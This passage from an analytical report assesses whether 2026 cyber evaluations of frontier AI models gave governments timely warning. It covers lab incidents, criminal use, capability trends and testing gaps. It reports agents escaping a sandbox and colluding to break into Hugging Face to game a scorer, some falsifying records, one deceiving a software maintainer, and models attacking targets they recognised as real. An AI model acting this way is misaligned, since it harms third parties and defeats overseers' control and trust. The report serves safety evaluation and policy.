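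A trial like this is also slow. Aguirre and colleagues published their results four months after it ended, and stronger models were available by then. It would be very difficult to recruit participants, run the attacks and analyse the results during a 30-day review of an unreleased model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest evidence that AI agents can break into a well-known technology company came from an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models, with some safeguards off, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw. According to OpenAI, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.

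METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated with each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited in the intended way. The agents were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

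This is strong evidence of capability, because nobody had prepared Hugging Face's systems for a test or planted a way in. But the evidence is about a large group of agents, so it doesn't show what any single agent could have done. METR found that together the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

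It is also stronger evidence about an internal research prototype, which OpenAI did not intend to release, than about GPT-5.6 Sol. The prototype was responsible for much of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller role. In AISI's later test on the hardened Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol working alone never succeeded.

The incident also revealed a worrying propensity, since agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. Containment was poor too. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about agents' activity on June 27, but staff decided they did not need to stop the run. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

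METR's account has some limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading because there were so many long transcripts. The data left out a small part of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

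### AISI's own incident

Later that month AISI had an accident of its own while comparing two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
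| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things it had left behind. If the runs had been independent, a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The dependence between runs makes the table weaker evidence about how the models compare than it looks.

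In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

The incident is mainly evidence of Mythos 5's propensities. It is weak evidence of how well the model can break into systems, since its most serious attempts failed. The agent had a difficult task and kept looking for ways to complete it, including ways that targeted real people. AISI had neither told it to deceive anyone nor told it to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake can't fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

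AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not escape from anything. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and it is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three that the company found among 141,006 test runs. The company later found a fourth. In each case, the instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave it access.

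| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four runs, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database | Told itself that it was in a simulation and continued |
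| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

In the first three cases that Anthropic reported, the models used basic, well-known techniques and found no complex flaws. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organisations when it published its report, and neither had noticed the break-in. These cases suggest that some real systems are easier targets than the harder simulated ones, so a model may be able to do real damage well before it scores highly on an advanced test.

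In July, Anthropic called the cases closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran part of Mythos 5's attempt with stronger hints that the target was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

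Anthropic had taken some comfort from seeing its newest model, an internal research model, stop by itself during the incident, but the model kept attacking in most of the reruns. A single incident can therefore make a model look safer than it is, just as a single successful test can.

For a more controlled comparison, Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem to behave better, but before doing anything harmful they always said they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

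### Attacks by criminals and governments

Records of deliberate attacks are better evidence about the models people can actually get than accidents during testing, which show what models do with their safeguards off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out parts of the attack or coordinated it, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen.

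In one case, a Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. All the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the Fable or Mythos models, even though these scored highest on its hacking tests. Attackers seem to have used models they could easily get, which were already capable enough for these attacks.

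Skill at hacking may also matter less than how well an attacker organises the work. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that orchestration had replaced technical skill as what separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. An attacker who coordinates several agents well may achieve more with an ordinary model than a careless attacker does with the best model available.

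Attacks have also become more automated. In April 2026, Google had not yet seen fully automated mass attacks on a wide scale (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By November, it had found what its analysts believe was the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. The targets included French media and education websites (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

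Google also counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly count was 11 earlier in the year and averaged 8 in 2025. It is unclear how many of these attacks involved AI. Many AI-written exploits fail. In October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

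On November 24, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the country's first attacks involving AI agents in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*. Two days later the centre's head, Florian Schütz, put the total at five attacks, four of them successful. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*). None caused significant disruption (EconoTimes, 2026, *Switzerland Confirms Five AI-Agent Attacks, Four Successful Breaches*). The true success rate is probably lower than four in five, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that works.

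In December Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider. The intruders got into subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A security team would have had very little time to respond.

The broadest count comes from the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), which lists 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. It considers AI use confirmed in 146 of them. The share in which AI reportedly did some of the attacking has risen quickly:

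| Year | Reported attacks | AI did some of the attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 (45%) |

Part of this rise may come from growing interest in the subject, since the site can only count attacks that somebody has written about. The site also includes frauds that used fake voices or videos, which have little to do with the skills in government tests. It lists 25 attacks that AI ran by itself, but Google claims to have found the first such attack, so the two presumably use different definitions.

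Attacks and test scores have both risen, but many other things changed over the same period. For example, models became cheaper, and free software for running teams of hacking agents became available. A better check would be whether higher-scoring models appear in more serious attacks, but that is difficult because only 119 of the 289 reports name the model.

### Would published scores have led anyone to expect this?

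Someone who followed AISI's results would have expected AI to become able to attack weakly defended companies, but might have expected it too late. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems in January 2026, in the first known accident. No model completed the range "The Last Ones" until April, and Opus 4.6 completed only half of the range's steps on average. AISI's scores on shorter tasks gave an earlier indication, since by 2025 the best models were already solving about half of the apprentice-level ones.

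The published scores would have been much less help in predicting the Hugging Face break-in. The prototype behind most of it had no public score, and AISI's range results came from agents working alone. METR had reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested. That gave some hint about propensity, but cheating on a software task is weak evidence that a model would join hundreds of other agents in attacking another company.

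Tests designed to measure propensity were not much better. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether the target was real.

The bad behaviour was hard to catch in testing partly because it was extremely rare overall but common in particular circumstances. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, yet Mythos 5 misbehaved about 80% of the time in a simulation of its own case. Running the usual tests more times might never have revealed the problem. Someone had to think of the right test, which in this case happened only after the accident.

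Ranking models by test score would have wrongly predicted which ones people would deliberately misuse. The Mythos models scored highest, but the attacks that Anthropic recorded involved weaker models that more people could use.

### What the public tests leave out

Several abilities that matter in real attacks are missing from the main public tests, or appear in them only in a limited form:

| Ability | What public tests show |
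|---|---|
| Attacking well-defended networks | Models can get past passive defences, but AISI's ranges have no active defenders |
| Stealth | A noisy break-in usually scores the same as a quiet one |
| Working in teams | AISI's range scores are for agents working alone |
| Deceiving people | Hacking puzzles and ranges rarely involve any people to deceive |
| Helping a human attacker | RAND's trial used models from 2025 with their safeguards on |
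| Attacking many targets at once | Each attempt usually has one target |
| Cryptanalysis, or breaking sound encryption | Puzzles mostly use encryption with a deliberate weakness |

Some of these gaps matter less than they seem. The attackers that Google studied gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, but still succeeded. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing, so stealth seems to matter little against some targets.

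The lack of team tests is more serious. If agents worked separately, testers could use one agent's success rate to estimate what 700 would achieve. They can't do this when agents share what they learn, because one agent's discovery can make the task easier for the others. A model that always fails a test when working alone could therefore still be dangerous in a large group.

Cryptanalysis could expose everyone who relies on a common form of encryption, whereas a break-in at one company harms that company and perhaps its customers. A cyber range is unlikely to reveal a model's skill at cryptanalysis, because a model can usually get through a network by finding mistakes in how people set it up. AI companies reportedly warned the American government about progress in cryptanalysis. Those warnings came from the companies' own research, and no public hacking test had predicted them.

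## Has the warning come early enough to act on?

Defenders need time to repair software and replace old equipment, so an accurate test result can still come too late. AISI tries to give earlier notice by tracking how fast models improve. If officials know the trend, they can prepare for an ability before any model has it.

### How AISI measures progress

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. AISI defines a task's length as the time an expert would need, which it has measured for over a third of the tasks in its suite and estimated for the rest. Models can use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Their success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, which lets AISI estimate each model's horizon.

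AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble the tasks in the suite. Its horizon would be longer at a 50% threshold. An attacker who can keep retrying might care more about the 50% figure, while 80% is closer to the reliability that a long attack requires.

Finally, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

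horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. The token limit makes every model look weaker than it is, but it lets AISI compare models from different years.

### From eight months to 4.7

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, whichever threshold it used. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) emerged. The gap between the two estimates grows quickly:

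| Doubling time | Growth in one year | A 16-minute horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

An official relying on the slower estimate would expect a two-hour horizon in two years. At the faster rate, it would arrive in 14 months, leaving ten fewer months to prepare.

Progress may not have sped up that winter. The chart in AISI's trends report goes back to early 2023, so the eight-month figure probably includes some slower early years. AISI also described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may already have been shorter.

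Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell whether these scores were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its July 2026 estimates did not settle the question, because the suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models well.

### How reliable is the trend?

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. METR's results for software tasks, which test a broader but related skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

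Mistakes in the expert times could matter more. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong, however, if the mistakes were mainly in the long tasks, which AISI knows least about. Only six tasks should take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has timed few people on any of the six. If even two of them happened to suit AI unusually well, the newest models would look better than they are.

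AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve is still more useful to a planner than a single score, which gives no indication of how soon the next improvement might come.

### Why saturation removes the warning

Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit. Because the tests included nothing longer, AISI could estimate the model's lowest plausible horizon but had little idea of the highest. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon at all.

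Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Researchers call this saturation, and it tends to happen just when models can do serious damage and officials most want a warning. The test shows each improvement clearly only while models are weak and there is little to fear.

OpenAI's own tests have the same problem. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reports that GPT-5.5 completed 96.3% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks, compared with 88.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 failed about two-thirds fewer tasks, although its score rose by only 8.1 points. The next model's score can rise by less than four points, however much better the model is.

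Stanford University warned in its 2026 AI Index that tests designed to be hard for years "are saturated in months", according to Axios. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Armadin sells AI-run security testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public benchmarks, but AISI's results also suggest that tests become saturated quickly.

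Testers can write harder tasks, but this takes time. AISI spent five months building its hardened Zero Energy network. At the February rate, the best models' horizon would have roughly doubled in that time. When AISI published its first results, two models had already solved the range on every completed attempt.

A near-perfect score still shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Officials mainly lose advance warning of what will come next, and so the chance to prepare for it.

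### April 2026: who knew about Mythos Preview?

The main public events took about four months:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and withholds it from the public | 0 |
| April 28 | The NSA and CAISI have access, but CISA does not | 21 |
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | 56 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards | 63 |
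| August 3 | The White House says its testing framework is complete | 118 |

Anthropic was the first to know about the model's hacking skills, presumably at least a few weeks before it announced the model. By the time of the announcement, it had already decided to offer the model only to a closed network of partners, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The British government also had some notice, because AISI tested the model before its deployment. It is unclear when Anthropic first told American officials.

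The public learned of Mythos Preview from its developer on April 7, and AISI published an independent assessment later that month. On April 28, Sabin reported that the White House was still negotiating access and that CISA had none. CISA had a particular need to try the model because it helps hospitals, utilities and other organisations protect themselves. Its staff could read the published reports but couldn't use the model to look for flaws in the systems they help defend. CAISI had access, but the administration had just pushed out CAISI's new leader after four days because of past work with Anthropic.

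The private response was fairly quick. Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, and the number of serious flaws disclosed by major organisations rose sharply in April and May. Governments took longer. In June, intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes alliance, which includes the United States and Britain, warned of more capable AI attacks. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. By then, more than two months had passed since Anthropic's announcement, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5.

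The announcement may have come late. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper models that anyone could download might already do much of what Mythos Preview did. They seem to have been partly right, since Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits. The announcement therefore probably gave defenders more time to prepare for models that build exploits than for models that find flaws.

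Defenders also had a harder job than attackers, because finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than repairing it everywhere. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant and now runs Armadin, told an April conference that attackers would have the advantage in the near term. But he thought fear of American retaliation would probably deter them from seriously damaging critical infrastructure.

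In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others published an open letter about the threat. It came amid a wave of attacks on critical infrastructure, including one on American water systems that apparently used an AI-written program. The signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). By then there were many warnings, but much less evidence that organisations were acting on them.

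The developer also gave the first public warning about the next big improvement. On September 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). AISI published its results from Zero Energy three months later.

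### December 2026: the encryption warnings

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that, as far as we know, nobody can solve quickly. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, chosen because researchers expect them to be hard even for a powerful quantum computer.

In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the older mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies are keeping the exact dates secret.

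According to VandeHei, the companies and the government began private talks in the summer. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Citing a Reuters report, Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Anthropic has held back its cryptography research since October and that Google largely stopped its own in November. OpenAI's pause became public on November 30.

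The government's public warning came on December 2. The NSA told organisations that run classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". If the summer talks concerned the same discoveries, officials knew about two to six months before the public did.

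No public account credits a government benchmark with the discovery. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so testing did play a part, but the companies used their own tests. The NSA may have a classified test that showed the same thing, though official statements mention only what the companies disclosed. A standard test for this ability would be hard to write, because the tester would need an unsolved problem and a way to recognise the answer.

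The government could improve defences during the secret period without explaining why. A June executive order had already set deadlines for federal agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography. In the autumn the NSA announced further measures for classified systems, citing quantum computing. It is unclear whether the AI discoveries influenced that announcement. An organisation that thought useful quantum computers were many years away would have had little reason to hurry.

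The warning was hard to interpret when it came. The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the government would not say which kinds of encryption had weaknesses, while experts who could explain the findings kept quiet. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, the NSA issued guidance telling operators to remove several common encryption methods but did not say that anyone had weakened them. The NSA suggested longer keys for RSA, a widely used method, as a stopgap for systems that could not yet switch.

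Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and was blunter. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods, needed replacing. A company with an old system could reasonably have wondered whether longer RSA keys would keep it safe for another year.

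*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in security companies rose. An American official had to reassure people that nobody was draining their bank accounts. Cybersecurity experts, however, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

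There was good reason to keep the warning vague. Naming the affected methods would have told hostile governments where to look, and intelligence officials already feared that China might steal the companies' work. The advice was also much the same whichever method was weak, because organisations needed to move to the post-quantum standards anyway. But the vagueness made it harder to decide which systems to replace first.

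Future warnings may reach the government earlier and the public later. Faisal reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it the first look at important code-breaking findings and require security clearances for some AI researchers. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If they are right, a long pause would make an adversary more likely to find the next weakness first.

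### What can defenders do with 30 days?

The American scheme's 30-day review leaves enough time for a fairly thorough test. At GPT-6 Astra's typical pace, a dozen attempts on Zero Energy would take about three weeks if run one after another, or two days if run in parallel. The results would also still be fairly current, because at the February rate the best models' horizon grows by only about 16% in 30 days.

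Repairs take much longer. A software company might fix a single flaw within days, but some customers will be slow to install the repair. Replacing encryption takes longer still. OpenAI and Anthropic knew about the weaknesses before almost anyone else and have plenty of money and expertise, but they still expect to need until mid-2027 to move all their systems to new encryption, although the most critical ones will finish earlier. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems, depending on the type of encryption, and until 2035 to move the rest.

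It is already too late to protect some secrets. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now so that they can read it once they have the means. New encryption can protect future messages, but not those that adversaries have already copied.

However, defenders have more than the 30 days, because trusted partners get a new model before the public does and most criminals get it later still. The review is most useful if officials tell defenders what they learn while it is under way. Defenders gain very little if officials share nothing during the 30 days.

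### Did governments already have enough warning?

There is a good case that the warning came early enough to act on, but was acted on slowly. By the end of 2025, AISI had reported a steep rise in apprentice-level scores and the first success on an expert-level task. That supports Meserole's view that the abilities seen in April 2026 should not have surprised anyone.

In mid-2025 the best models had a horizon of just over an hour at a 50% success rate. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach eight hours, a full working day, by about mid-2027. At the February rate, it would do so by about September 2026. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, about a year earlier than the slower estimate and several months earlier than the faster one. Both estimates were too late, but they showed that governments needed to prepare soon.

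If the White House had issued Executive Order 14409 in January instead of June, the classified tests could have been ready before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Businesses had less information because AISI did not publish its February estimate until after it had tested GPT-5.5. British officials could have known about the faster rate for roughly two months before the April announcement, while a company outside government would still have been planning around the eight-month figure. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice for businesses, so that advice may have conveyed some of the urgency without giving the figure.

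Governments also can't tell from a trend which danger will come next. AISI says its evidence doesn't show when models will reach a particular threshold, or how well they would do against defended systems. A time horizon measured on hacking puzzles couldn't be used to predict when a discovery in pure mathematics would come. Governments were partly prepared for the encryption findings because they had spent years worrying about quantum computers, and post-quantum cryptography happens to protect against both.

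## Which models does an opt-in scheme miss?

Governments can only measure trends in the models they manage to test. For a closed model, that depends on the developer.

### Who has agreed to testing

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the American institute, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Between those dates, Google, one of the leading American developers, went just over 20 months without a publicly announced testing agreement with CAISI.

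The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST did not say in its announcement whether a company must submit every new model or can choose which ones.

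Anthropic and OpenAI, which work with Britain's AISI voluntarily, made all the closed models in its best-known cyber results from 2026, including those from "The Last Ones" and Zero Energy.

In June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to federal reviews, and officials were pressing it by email to take part, according to a New York Times report cited in Stanciuc's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026). The title of an article published the next day, Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026), suggests that a deal was close.

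Meta then attended the August 4 White House meeting where officials presented the new framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. In September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, went to another White House event, where the administration unveiled a non-binding accord. Companies that join it promise internal controls, regular stress tests and independent evaluators, according to Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026). But Meta could keep these promises without giving the government a model, and it is unclear whether Meta ever signed an agreement with CAISI.

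People familiar with the framework told the Wall Street Journal that Meta and SpaceX, which now controls xAI, might not have to submit models because the framework covers only state-of-the-art ones. The article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), reported that the framework was most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The NSA has not named the companies taking part, Defense One noted in August. The closest thing to a public list is the attendance at the August 4 meeting, which also included Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller firms, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). But a company can attend a briefing without ever submitting anything.

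### Models that stay inside the company

Under the executive order, the government gets access to a covered model before the developer shares it with trusted partners. If a developer never plans to share a model with anyone, the review may never begin.

Unreleased models may already be an important gap in an opt-in scheme. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

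An unreleased model can still do damage, even though criminals can't sign up to use it. An internal OpenAI prototype that the company had not intended to release was responsible for much of the Hugging Face break-in. Spies might also steal a model or the research done with it, as intelligence officials feared with the work on encryption. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

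NIST and VandeHei report that CAISI and the NSA have examined some unreleased models. But outsiders can't tell whether the agencies saw each company's strongest model or only the ones it was preparing to sell.

Tying reviews to release could also widen this gap. A company that expects a review to bring delays or official pressure has a reason to postpone the release and keep using the model internally, where its engineers would still benefit from it. The government might then learn nothing about the model.

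### Updated and modified versions

Developers often change a model after testers have seen it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The White House has not published the American framework, so outsiders don't know whether it requires a new review after such a change. Testing every small update would take testers a lot of time, but a rule that covered only models with new names could miss a large improvement to an existing one.

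People other than the developer can modify open-weight models. The licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. TechInformed reports that some businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and that products above a certain size must display its branding. These are commercial conditions, and a criminal would probably ignore them.

AISI says that anyone with a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Further training can also improve its skills. A government's score for the original model is therefore closer to a minimum for what people can eventually do with it. No government could test every modified copy, and many copies will be on private computers that officials don't know about.

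### American open-weight models

The White House exempted American open-weight models from the framework it presented at a meeting with companies in August 2026. According to Ramkumar, it was trying to make AI safer without slowing innovation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials said at the meeting that they were considering including these models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include them. China's Xinhua news agency reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. It is unclear whether the government has since changed the rule.

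There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Open-weight models have been weaker at hacking than the best closed ones, and AISI lists several benefits of publishing them. For instance, a hospital could run one on its own computers without sending patient data to another company, and researchers can do safety work that requires access to the weights.

But testing before release is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because officials who find a problem later can only warn people about it. The exemption would also let a developer avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, although few companies would give away their best product for that reason.

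### Testing Chinese models without permission

The American framework does not invite foreign developers. A White House official said the tests are for the most advanced American models, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). CAISI instead tests leading Chinese models once they become available.

In late 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. It compared the model with several American models and with earlier models from DeepSeek, using its version of CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known vulnerabilities, and the Cybench puzzles:

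| Model | CVE-Bench tasks solved | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open-weight) | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (open-weight) | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open-weight) | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open-weight) | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open-weight) | 26.7% | 16.7% |

CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It beat DeepSeek V3.1 on CVE-Bench but not on Cybench. The best open-weight model on Cybench was American, so the August exemption covered a kind of model that had recently been competitive with China's best. But Cybench's solutions are public, and some of the models may have trained on them.

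R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek R1, solved more than twice as many Cybench tasks as the original. Someone who relied on the original's score would have badly underestimated the updated model.

CAISI also looked at how widely people were using Kimi K2 Thinking. In its first month, the model had about a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had in its first month, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. Low use makes widespread harm less likely, but a capable criminal group needs only one copy to cause harm.

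CAISI published these results on December 12, 2025, 36 days after the model's release. The following summer, it published results for GLM-5.2 22 days after release and for Kimi K3 after seven.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

In their joint assessment, published a few days before the planned release of Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI found that it was the best open-weight model they had tested at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, including partial credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it was well behind the leading American models:

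| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts at "The Last Ones" | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best models |

The gap on "The Last Ones" is probably real despite the small number of attempts. If two models were equally good, a split as uneven as one success against seven would happen only about 2% of the time. But Kimi K3's one success shows that it can complete a whole attack on an undefended network, which only four models, all closed, had done before.

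Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The two institutes had to test the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares what the models can do, but it exaggerates Kimi K3's disadvantage for a criminal choosing between models that anyone can use, because an American model that is much better at hacking may be less useful if it refuses to help.

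The assessment was also incomplete, because the institutes could run only some of their tests. CAISI normally combines many tests into one overall score, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. Kimi K3's overall score came from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. If Kimi K3 is much worse at exploiting Chrome than at other kinds of hacking, the score understates its general hacking ability.

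TechInformed confirms that Moonshot has since published the weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for an ordinary home computer, but an attacker could rent machines that can run it. The assessment gave defenders a little notice, but neither the American nor the British arrangements would have let officials delay the release, even if the results had been much worse.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

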